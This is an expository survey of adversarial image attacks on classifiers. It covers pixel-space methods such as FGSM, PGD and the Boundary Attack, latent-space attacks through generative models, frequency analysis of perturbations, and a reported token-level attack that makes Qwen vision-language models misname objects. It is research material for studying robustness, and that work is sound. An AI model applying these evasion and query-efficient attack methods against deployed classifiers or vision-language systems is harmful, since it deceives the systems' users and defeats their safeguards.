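# Adversarial images from pixel noise and from generative models: visible artifacts, limited search and reconstruction error

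## Adversarial images and generative models: the background

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a person still sees the original content but an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, mislabels it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that small changes also mislead the deep neural networks that recognise images. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken a large share of them. According to NIST, building a model that resists such changes and stays accurate on ordinary inputs is still an open problem.

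Attackers make adversarial images in two main ways. In a pixel-space attack, they choose a separate change for every pixel value. In a latent-space attack, they use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, and change the numbers in the list.

### Images as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, therefore has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. We can treat the image as a point in a space of n = 150,528 dimensions, with one axis for each number. A step along one axis brightens or darkens only one colour of one pixel. Almost every point in this space looks like television static. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie on a low-dimensional set within the space, called the data manifold.

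In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write a classifier as a function F that takes an image x and returns one number for each class. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, there are 1,000 classes. The network's layers first produce a raw score for each class, called a logit. A final operation, the softmax, converts the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the largest value. Every point in image space has a label, and the surfaces where the label changes are called decision boundaries.

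An adversarial example is an input x′, made by altering an input x, that a classifier C mislabels even though the true label y has not changed, so C(x′) ≠ y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen in advance. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values.

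No formula can check that the true label is unchanged, since that is a judgement people make. Pixel-space attacks use distance as a stand-in. Write δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, the list of n changes. Two norms, or measures of length, recur:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make, measured in the chosen norm. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attack can change every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in a standard 8-bit image.

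Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. Suppose an attack moves all 150,528 values by exactly 8/255, which adds a faint grain to the whole picture. The ℓ2 length of the change is (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. Turning a black patch of 7×7 pixels pure white gives almost the same ℓ2 length, 12.1, with an ℓ∞ size of 1, the maximum possible. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they use the norms mainly because earlier work did.

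The number of dimensions also helps to explain why faint changes work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker changes each value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large the image is, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

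### The sign attack and projected gradient descent

Both of the standard pixel-space attacks use the loss L(x, y), the quantity that training makes small. It is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, lists for each of the n values how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the direction of each entry, up or down, and takes one step:

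x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, this changed the GoogLeNet network's label for an ImageNet photograph. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a simple classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked test images at ε = 0.25. A change this large would be extreme for a photograph, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack.

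Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original and, in practice, also to the range from 0 to 1. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found that the runs ended at widely separated perturbations with very similar losses, and took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better within the same budget, a well-supported conjecture. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images paired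 with their correct labels. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, correctly labelled 46% of images under the strongest attacks they tried.

PGD fixes the budget ε and tries to maximize the loss within it. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label. PGD's results are reported as a success rate at a given ε, which is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. The other attacks' results are reported as a distance, so comparisons between the two kinds need some care.

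### What the attacker knows

The formulas above use the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with white-box access, meaning access to the network's full architecture and weights. Attackers with less access have to find a substitute for the gradient.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds or borrows a substitute network, uses its gradients to make an image that fools it, and submits that image to the real target. This works because different networks often make the same mistakes. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios for images made against several substitutes at once. But success generally depends on how similar the networks are, which the attacker may not know.

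A score-based attacker can submit images and see the model's output probabilities. The attacker can then estimate a gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the probabilities change. Changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries per gradient, so practical methods use far fewer, carefully chosen queries.

A hard-label attacker receives only the predicted class. Brendel and colleagues made the first such attack that worked on ImageNet-sized problems, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise or, for a targeted attack, a photograph from the target class. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the original image in random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. On ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, its median squared change to the image was about a third larger than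 that of DeepFool and less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's method, both of which are white-box attacks.

According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026), hard-label search in pixel space takes thousands of queries, whereas NIST says recent black-box techniques typically need under a thousand. The two figures need not conflict, because an attacker can usually find a smaller perturbation by making more queries.

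### Four kinds of generative model

A generator or decoder G turns a latent code z, a list of k numbers, into an image of n numbers, where k is usually much smaller than n. A latent-space attack changes z and gives G(z) to the classifier. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, for attacks on any internal representation of a network. Since a decoded image may differ slightly from the original photograph at every pixel, many attacks that change z drop the norm limit and require only that the image look natural and keep its true label. The result is called an unrestricted adversarial example. To attack a particular photograph this way, the attacker first needs a code for it, and models differ in how they supply one.

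**Autoencoder.** An encoder E turns an image x into a code z = E(x), and a decoder G turns the code back into an image, G(E(x)). Training pushes this copy towards the original, and the remaining difference is the reconstruction error. Encoding an image takes a single pass through E. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) use an encoder that divides height and width by a factor f. With f = 8, a 224×224 image becomes a 28×28 grid, and with four numbers in each cell, k would be 3,136, one forty-eighth of n. Training on pixel differences alone gives blurry copies, so Rombach and colleagues add a loss that compares images through a neural network's features, and a second network that penalises patches that do not look real. A plain autoencoder has no rule for which codes are likely, so a code picked at random may decode to nonsense.

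**Variational autoencoder (VAE).** The VAE supplies that rule through its encoder, which takes an image and outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate of the code (Kingma and Welling, 2019, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*). The model draws z at random from the distribution these define. The decoder takes z and outputs a distribution over images, whose average usually serves as the picture. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data. In the usual VAE, this bound is a reward for accurate reconstruction minus a penalty for codes that stray from a fixed distribution, typically a standard bell curve in every coordinate. A VAE can therefore encode a given photograph, normally by using the mean as its code, and can also generate new images from random codes. Its pictures tend to be less sharp than a GAN's.

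**Generative adversarial network (GAN).** A GAN's generator, G, takes only a random code, z, and produces an image. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make that harder. ("Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) GANs can produce very convincing pictures, although Kingma and Welling note that they tend to miss parts of the range of real images. A GAN has no encoder, so finding a code for a given photograph is a separate task, called inversion. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) judges the result by whether the decoded image looks real and whether it matches the input. One approach adjusts z by gradient descent until G(z) resembles the photograph. Another, which *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) describes, trains a network to recover codes from generated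 images, whose codes are already known. This provides unlimited training data, but the data includes no real photographs.

**Latent diffusion model.** A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise to the data in varying amounts and teaches a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, often with a text prompt, and removes the noise step by step. Rombach and colleagues run this process on the codes of an autoencoder, which takes much less computation than running it on pixels, and decode once at the end. The model can encode a given photograph at two levels. The autoencoder's encoder produces z in one pass. DDIM inversion can then run the denoising steps in reverse to find a noisy latent from which the model would regenerate roughly the same image. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists DDIM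 inversion among the standard ingredients of diffusion-based attacks on images.

### Measuring image quality

Fidelity is how closely an adversarial image matches its original in everything the attack did not need to change. Guo and colleagues list four common measures of image quality, three of which compare an image with its original.

| Measure | What it compares | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | an image pair, value by value | higher |
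| SSIM (structural similarity index) | an image pair, by brightness, contrast and structure | higher, up to 1 |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | an image pair, through a neural network's features | lower, down to 0 |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | two whole sets of images, through a neural network's features | lower |

For values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. Like the ℓ2 norm, it ignores how the change is distributed across the image, so the faint grain at 8/255 and the white 7×7 square both score about 30.1 decibels. SSIM and LPIPS come closer to human judgement because they compare patterns as well as individual values. FID measures the distance between two sets of images using the averages of their features and the way those features vary together. A low FID shows that a batch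 of attacked images resembles natural images as a group, but not that any one of them still resembles the photograph it came from, so a batch of realistic pictures of the wrong things could score well. Some researchers also ask people to pick out the altered images, since the computed scores do not always agree with human judgement.

### Two problems

Khine and colleagues describe weaknesses in both approaches and propose a method meant to fix them. A search free to change every pixel value tends to add high-frequency content, meaning variation over a few pixels, which people see as noise once the budget is large enough. A search through a generative model avoids much of that noise, but it can vary only k numbers and reach only images that G can generate, which limits the diversity of pictures and changes an attack can produce. Its reconstruction is also imperfect, so G(E(x)) differs from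 the photograph before the attack changes anything.

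## Why changing pixels independently produces fine-grained noise

Pixel-space attacks tend to produce fine-grained noise, although their formulas contain no term for it. This noise comes from the norms that limit the attacks, the smoothness of natural images, the patterns that classifiers learn, and the small filters inside most image networks. There are many exceptions, and how visible the noise is depends mostly on how much the attack is allowed to change the image.

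### Norms that ignore neighbouring pixels

Shuffling the entries of a perturbation δ, so that the change meant for one pixel lands on another, leaves its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms the same, because both depend only on the sizes of the changes. A smooth patch of extra brightness can therefore have the same norms as bright dots scattered across the whole picture.

Researchers describe how fine a pattern is by writing it as a sum of waves. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, turns a grid of d×d pixel values into d×d coefficients, each giving the strength of one cosine wave. Low-frequency waves rise and fall slowly across the picture, while the highest-frequency wave alternates from each pixel to the next. The Fourier transform is similar but uses slightly different waves. The square of a coefficient is the energy at that frequency.

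With the usual scaling, the transform preserves length:

‖δ‖₂ = ‖DCT(δ)‖₂

By Parseval's theorem, a change to an image has the same ℓ2 norm whether it is measured in pixels or in the coefficients of an orthonormal frequency transform. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) uses this to draw random noise of a fixed size at chosen frequencies. The theorem also means that an ℓ2 limit counts a unit of energy equally at every frequency. If g is the gradient of the loss, the change of length ε that raises the loss fastest is, to a first approximation, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which is the gradient rescaled. Each frequency has the same share of the energy in δ as in g, so the classifier alone determines how fine the pattern is.

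Fine waves also outnumber coarse ones. On a 224×224 grid, the waves in the lowest eighth of the range in each direction make up 1/64 of the total, about 1.6%. A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency therefore has more than 98% of its energy outside that group and looks like television static. According to Guo and colleagues, many different perturbations fool a given network, but algorithms that search the full space almost always find high-frequency ones.

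The ℓ∞ norm leads to a similar result in a different way. The sign step against a linear classifier with weights w₁ to wₙ changes each value by δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). This raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a row have the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4. The sign step changes them by +ε, −ε, +ε and −ε, which raises the score by ε. Brightening all four by ε would not change the score, because the weights add up to zero. Across the whole image, the pattern of +ε and −ε follows the signs of the weights, so it looks like fine-grained noise where the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, though it is smooth where neighbouring weights share a sign.

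Taking the sign can also add fine detail that the gradient lacked, since a pixel with almost no influence on the score moves as far as the most influential one. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, note that taking the sign shifts some low-frequency information into high frequencies. For example, the sign of a sine wave is a square wave with hard edges, and about 19% of a square wave's energy lies at higher odd multiples of the original frequency (three times, five times, seven times and so on).

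In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried to prove the stronger claim that a limit on the size of the change favours high frequencies. They show that the sum of the absolute pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the image's zero-frequency component, its overall brightness. They conclude that an attacker who wants a small change should leave low frequencies alone. The inequality is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another. It holds for every frequency, since each Fourier component is a sum of the pixel changes multiplied by numbers of magnitude one.

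### Natural images have little fine detail

A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency stands out in a photograph because most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found this pattern when they averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes the decline towards high frequencies as a power law. JPEG files are small partly because the format can discard much of the fine detail without anyone noticing.

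The perturbation is far weaker than the image at low frequencies, so the broad shapes survive, but it can be stronger than the image at the highest frequencies. Two neighbouring pixels in a clear sky may have the same value. After an attack with a budget of 8/255, they can differ by 16 of the 255 steps, which makes the sky look grainy. The same change is harder to see in gravel or leaves, where neighbouring pixels already differ a good deal. This grain also moves the image away from the data manifold.

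The steep decline makes some measurements easy to misread. Wang and colleagues attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and SimBA, a black-box method. They divided the change in each DCT coefficient by the image's own coefficient and found that all four attacks altered mostly middle and high frequencies. But the image's coefficients are small at high frequencies, so even a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would give a similar result. The perturbation budgets were also large, at 38/255 for PGD and 51/255 for SimBA. Such ratios are a reasonable guide to what stands out in a picture, but a less reliable guide to where an attack's energy goes.

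### Texture that people ignore

The gradient determines the pattern, and gradients contain fine detail partly because it helps networks classify images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on photographs after filtering out the lower frequencies. The networks still reached 50% accuracy across 1,000 classes, although what remained of the photographs was nearly invisible to people. The researchers had to rescale the pixel values to show it in print. When they kept only the low frequencies, which reduced the images to globs of colour, accuracy stayed above 30%.

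A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label in ordinary images but that a small change to the pixels can remove or reverse. Training only for accuracy does not penalize the use of such features. Yin and colleagues cite an extreme case, a version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel indicated the digit. Networks trained on it did poorly when that pixel was removed. Networks can rely on faint texture in photographs in a similar way. An attack that adds a little of the texture a network associates with another class changes the network's score a great deal, while a person sees only noise.

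Wang and colleagues looked for the frequencies of these features in CIFAR-10. They altered a randomly chosen image until its representation inside a network matched that of a different image. The alterations lay mainly at middle frequencies when the network was ordinarily trained and mainly at low frequencies when it was adversarially trained.

Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, compared the frequencies a network uses to classify an image correctly with those that make an attack on it work. For each image, they trained a mask that weakens or removes Fourier components, keeping as little as possible while the network still gave the correct label. They trained a second mask on the attacked version to keep what was needed to preserve the wrong label. For a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10, the two sets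 of masks had a correlation of 0.60 for PGD and 0.66 for an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation, using a measure that can detect non-linear relationships. A linear measure gave only 0.30 and 0.25, and the match varied widely from image to image. Attacks seem to exploit the frequencies that a network relies on, but the link is loose.

### Small convolution kernels

Some networks learn more from fine texture than others do. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. A kernel often covers only 3×3 pixels. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that these small kernels bias learning towards high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and that adversarial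 perturbations therefore tend to be high-frequency too.

Their argument starts from a 2018 theorem by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks, which stack L layers without any non-linear operations between them. A network like this reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels, with a list of weights β. Many choices of β fit the training data equally well, and the design of the layers affects which one gradient descent finds. If every pixel connects to every unit, training finds the β with the smallest ℓ2 norm, whatever the depth. If the layers are convolutions with kernels as wide as the image, training instead minimises

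‖β̂‖₂⁄L

Here β̂ is the Fourier transform of β, and the subscript 2/L means that the norm depends on the depth. Minimising this norm favours weights that use only a few frequencies, more strongly as the network gets deeper. The theorem does not determine whether those frequencies are high or low.

The uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis implies that a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. For example, a plain average of three neighbouring pixels still passes a third of the amplitude of a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel. In a stack of convolutions, β̂ is the product of the kernels' Fourier transforms. Ortega Caro and colleagues use these facts to conclude that narrowing the kernels raises the share of β̂'s energy at high frequencies. Since the gradient of a linear network's score is β, an attack on the network should also favour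 high frequencies.

The proof covers only linear networks, so the evidence for the networks people use comes from experiments. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) report the most complete experiments in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*. They trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with kernels ranging from 3×3 pixels to 32×32, the full size of the image. As the kernels grew, the high-frequency share of the energy fell, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

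A second comparison separates the effect of small kernels from that of reusing one kernel across the whole image. It used "locally connected" networks, which have small kernels but separate weights at every position. Perturbations against these networks had less high-frequency energy than perturbations against true convolutional networks, so small kernels alone do not account for the bias. Small kernels raised the frequency of the perturbations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, but the results differed on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, which contain little useful fine detail.

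In their most direct test, the researchers added a faint signal to every CIFAR-10 image, using a different signal for each class. They tried signals at low, medium and high frequencies. A network that picked up the signal could classify the images almost perfectly. All the linear networks in the table reached 100% accuracy with the low-frequency signal, but their accuracy differed sharply with the medium- and high-frequency signals.

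| Linear network with three hidden layers | Accuracy with no signal | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernels, shared weights | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small kernels, separate weights | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Full-width kernels, shared weights | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |

Vision transformers provide another check because they use little or no convolution. They cut the image into square patches and relate the patches to one another. On CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues found more low-frequency energy in perturbations against transformers than in those against a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. The only convolution-like part of these transformers is the first layer, which applies the same weights to every patch. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further. Ortega Caro and colleagues found the same pattern among networks trained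 on ImageNet, where perturbations against convolutional networks had the highest frequencies, those against transformers had the lowest, and those against hybrids of the two were in between.

The bias affects the form of the perturbation far more than the success of the attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD fooled every architecture at least 99.7% of the time. In theory, the spectra of the weights and perturbations should match closely for a linear network, but their rank correlation was only between 0.24 and 0.35. The paper suggests that an attack needs only some of the features a network has learned, and so leaves many of them untouched.

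Other parts of a convolutional network can add regular grids to the gradient. Many networks save computation with a stride of two, applying the kernel only at every second position. With a 3×3 kernel, the pixels along each row then alternate between contributing to one output and contributing to two, and over the whole image a pixel contributes to one, two or four. The gradient at a pixel sums the contributions from all of these outputs, so its size tends to vary in a repeating pattern. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window and sends the gradient back only to that value's position. Both effects can leave a faint grid in the perturbation. A sign step discards differences in size, so the grid should be clearer in ℓ2 attacks.

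### How far the tendency holds

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and measured the perturbations that succeeded. Against an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations' energy was roughly even across all frequencies, so the attack did not avoid low ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues cite this result as evidence that perturbations consist mainly of high-frequency information. That is fair if it means that most of the component waves are high-frequency, or that natural images have much less energy at those frequencies.

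The perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum like that of natural images. Yin and colleagues also added single waves to images without using an attack algorithm, and the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some strong waves (ℓ2 length 24) cut accuracy below 10%, though people could still recognise the content. Removing fine detail, as JPEG does, cannot make a network robust, because an attacker can use the frequencies that remain.

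Maiya and colleagues show that the tendency toward fine-grained noise also depends on the data. They computed how strongly each frequency of a perturbation affects a network's output. High frequencies mattered most for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low and middle frequencies mattered most for ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, even without adversarial training. The pattern held for a second architecture, ℓ2 attacks and shrunken ImageNet pictures. They also trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies masked. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

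Much of the early evidence for high-frequency perturbations came from CIFAR-10, so this is a serious qualification. Wang and colleagues, for example, concluded from CIFAR-10 that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from high frequencies to low ones. Maiya and colleagues repeated the measurement on the larger datasets and found that the networks already relied on low frequencies. Their results are compatible with those of Caro and colleagues. The data determine which frequencies are useful, and the architecture affects which of those a network learns.

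Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this mixed picture:

- *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that middle and high frequencies do most of the work in attacks on convolutional networks, and low and middle ones in attacks on transformers.
- *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examines PGD perturbations against a standard ImageNet transformer. They depend less on high frequencies than those against the study's CIFAR-10 network, but strongly on middle ones. Both the data and the budget differ between the two cases.
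- *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricts PGD to one frequency band at a time and attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The low-frequency version succeeded 79% of the time and the high-frequency version 82%.
- *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) finds broad high-frequency energy in pixel-space perturbations and far less in those from its own latent-space method.

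*SRAP* (2026) analyses perturbations that protect portraits from face-swapping software. It splits each perturbation into layers, each the product of one column pattern and one row pattern, and ranks the layers by energy. On ten face images, the top 50 layers held 83% of the energy, and 93% of the remainder was high-frequency. Fine-grained residue outside the top layers therefore made up only about 16% of the total energy, although the top layers may also contain some high-frequency energy. The result suggests that a perturbation can look like noise and still have considerable structure, but the evidence is limited to ten images and one unusual task.

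### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Guo and colleagues tested whether an attack needs high frequencies by keeping only the lowest DCT coefficients of the perturbation and setting the rest to zero. They started with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on a ResNet-50 network. The typical change is the square root of the average squared change, measured on a scale of 255 steps.

| Numbers the attack could vary | Success rate | Typical change per value |
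|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 1.3 steps |
| 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 steps |
| 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 steps |
| 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 steps |

With only 1/64 of the usual degrees of freedom, the attack still fooled the network every time, but it needed a larger change to the image. This fits the idea that high frequencies make an attack easier but aren't necessary.

Restricting the noise to low frequencies helps most when the attacker has no gradient. Random changes fooled the network more often when they were low-frequency, so a search by trial and error wasted fewer queries. The original Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,020 queries to reach a small perturbation, while the low-frequency version needed 1,128. The restriction also reduced the queries for a targeted attack that uses the model's scores from 22,389 to 12,444. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a more recent black-box attack, still draws its noise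 from a low-frequency space, with 9,408 dimensions for a 224×224 image.

Low-frequency changes also pass through defences that remove fine detail. When Guo and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of the network, the original Boundary Attack made no progress. The low-frequency version still reduced its perturbation to about the same small size as without compression, though it took 30,000 queries.

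*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared four attacks restricted to equal numbers of DCT coefficients, taken from the low, middle or high frequencies or at random. At the main setting, each attack kept about 18% of the coefficients. The low-frequency attack did best in every setting, which rules out the possibility that it works better simply because it has fewer options to try. Against adversarially trained ImageNet networks, it often beat the unrestricted attack too. It also got past the four best defences from a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The winning defence added a filter to remove adversarial noise, but the filter gave no protection against low-frequency attacks.

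Against undefended networks, the unrestricted attack was better. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that these networks have weaknesses at nearly all frequencies, since an unrestricted attack can use all of them. Adversarial training reduces the high-frequency weaknesses more than the low-frequency ones, so successful attacks on defended networks shift towards smoother patterns. On CIFAR-10, however, restricting the attack only weakened it. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the images, because 32×32 pixels can represent only a limited range of frequencies.

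### When the noise becomes visible

The budget limits how far apart two neighbouring pixels can move. The table shows the extreme case, in which an attack changes every value by the full ε.

| Budget ε | Largest gap opened between two equal neighbours | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2 steps | 48.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 8 steps | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 16 steps | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 32 steps | 24.0 dB |
| 32/255 | 64 steps | 18.0 dB |

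Smooth blotches of colour can be easier to notice than fine grain of the same amplitude, because human vision is less sensitive to very fine patterns. Sharma and colleagues describe their perturbations with no frequency restriction as imperceptible even at 16/255 and 32/255, but their low-frequency ones as visible at 16/255. Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible at 4/255 on ImageNet, and the lower budget probably explains much of the difference. These are all the researchers' own judgements of example images, and they depend on picture size and viewing distance. At 16/255, grain in a patch of sky is often easy to see on a full-size screen.

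The Boundary Attack shrinks its perturbation gradually, so an attacker who can make only a few queries tends to leave more noise. Guo and colleagues counted a run as successful once the mean squared change fell to 0.001, about the same as moving every value by 8/255. The original attack's successful runs took a median of 4,020 queries to reach that level. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, the low-frequency attack had made its perturbation fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, while the original attack's perturbation was still well above the threshold after 8,000.

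Targeted attacks usually need larger changes too, because the closest decision boundary seldom leads to the chosen class. Sharma and colleagues therefore doubled their budget from 16/255 to 32/255, but their low-frequency attack still could not make defended networks give the chosen label when it had to transfer from other networks.

Transfer attacks need a larger pixel budget because the attacker optimises against a network other than the target. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports that transfer attacks on vision-language models mostly use budgets of 8/255 to 16/255. The paper's attack has white-box access to the target and needs a much smaller budget. A vision-language model turns each region of an image into a list of numbers, called a token, before its language model reads it. The attack adjusts the pixels until every token resembles the token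 at the same position in a different picture.

Zhang and colleagues counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original was there. At a budget of 4/255, the attack achieved this for 38.2% of image pairs on Qwen3-VL and 33.0% on the older Qwen2.5-VL. At 16/255, the rate on Qwen3-VL was 72%. On video, the attack reached 35.9% at only 1/255.

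The method of attack also made a large difference. An attack that optimised the model's written answer instead of its tokens stayed at around 24% on images, even when the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Zhang and colleagues' small budgets were for perturbations that did not have to work on other models or survive compression and resizing. An attacker who needs either would have to allow a larger change, and therefore more visible noise.

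## What confining the search to a generator's images costs

A pixel-space attack can change an image in n independent directions, but a latent-space attack can change any given image in at most k. The latent-space attack therefore usually has to change the image more before the classifier errs. The size of the extra change depends on the angle between the classifier's gradient and the directions that the generator G allows.

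### The manifold assumption

Under the manifold assumption, natural images lie on or close to the data manifold, M. A k-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space from close up, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the tangent space at an image x as all the directions in which a small step from x stays close to M. If x is a photograph of a cup, turning the cup slightly moves the image in such a direction, but brightening one pixel and darkening its neighbour does not.

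Every small perturbation δ is the sum of a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, call δ on-manifold if it lies wholly inside the tangent space and off-manifold if it is wholly at right angles to it. Similarly, an adversarial example is on-manifold if it lies on M and off-manifold otherwise.

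Nobody knows M for real photographs, so researchers use a generator as a stand-in. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) keeps the two sets apart by calling one the data manifold and the other the generator manifold. For a small change ζ to a code z, the decoded image is approximately

G(z + ζ) ≈ G(z) + Jζ

where J is the table of derivatives, with n rows and k columns, that gives the effect of each code number on each pixel value. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that for a well-trained autoencoder these derivatives map directions in the code to tangent directions of the data manifold. A short latent search is therefore close to a search in a k-dimensional flat subspace of image space.

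### How ordinary perturbations leave the manifold

To test whether adversarial examples leave the manifold, Stutz, Hein and Schiele built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew (*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, 2018). It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 Google fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, and drawn at 28×28 pixels. The program that draws the letters is a perfect decoder, and its latent code consists of the letter, the font and six transformation numbers. The researchers also used handwritten digits from EMNIST, clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and celebrity faces from CelebA, which they shrank to 56×48 pixels and classified as male or female.

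They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. For each attacked letter x′ in FONTS, they then looked for the nearest image that the decoder could draw, with the letter and font held fixed:

π(x′) = dec(z*), where z* minimises ‖dec(z) − x′‖₂

The image on the manifold nearest to x′ was almost always the original x. The distance from x′ to the manifold was therefore about ‖δ‖₂, the full length of the perturbation, which means that δ was almost at right angles to the manifold. If a sizeable part of δ had been along the manifold, the nearest image would have been a slightly shifted or rotated letter. For EMNIST, where the true manifold is unknown, the researchers approximated it near each image with the flat space through the image's 50 nearest neighbours. The result was the same, and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack also left the manifold.

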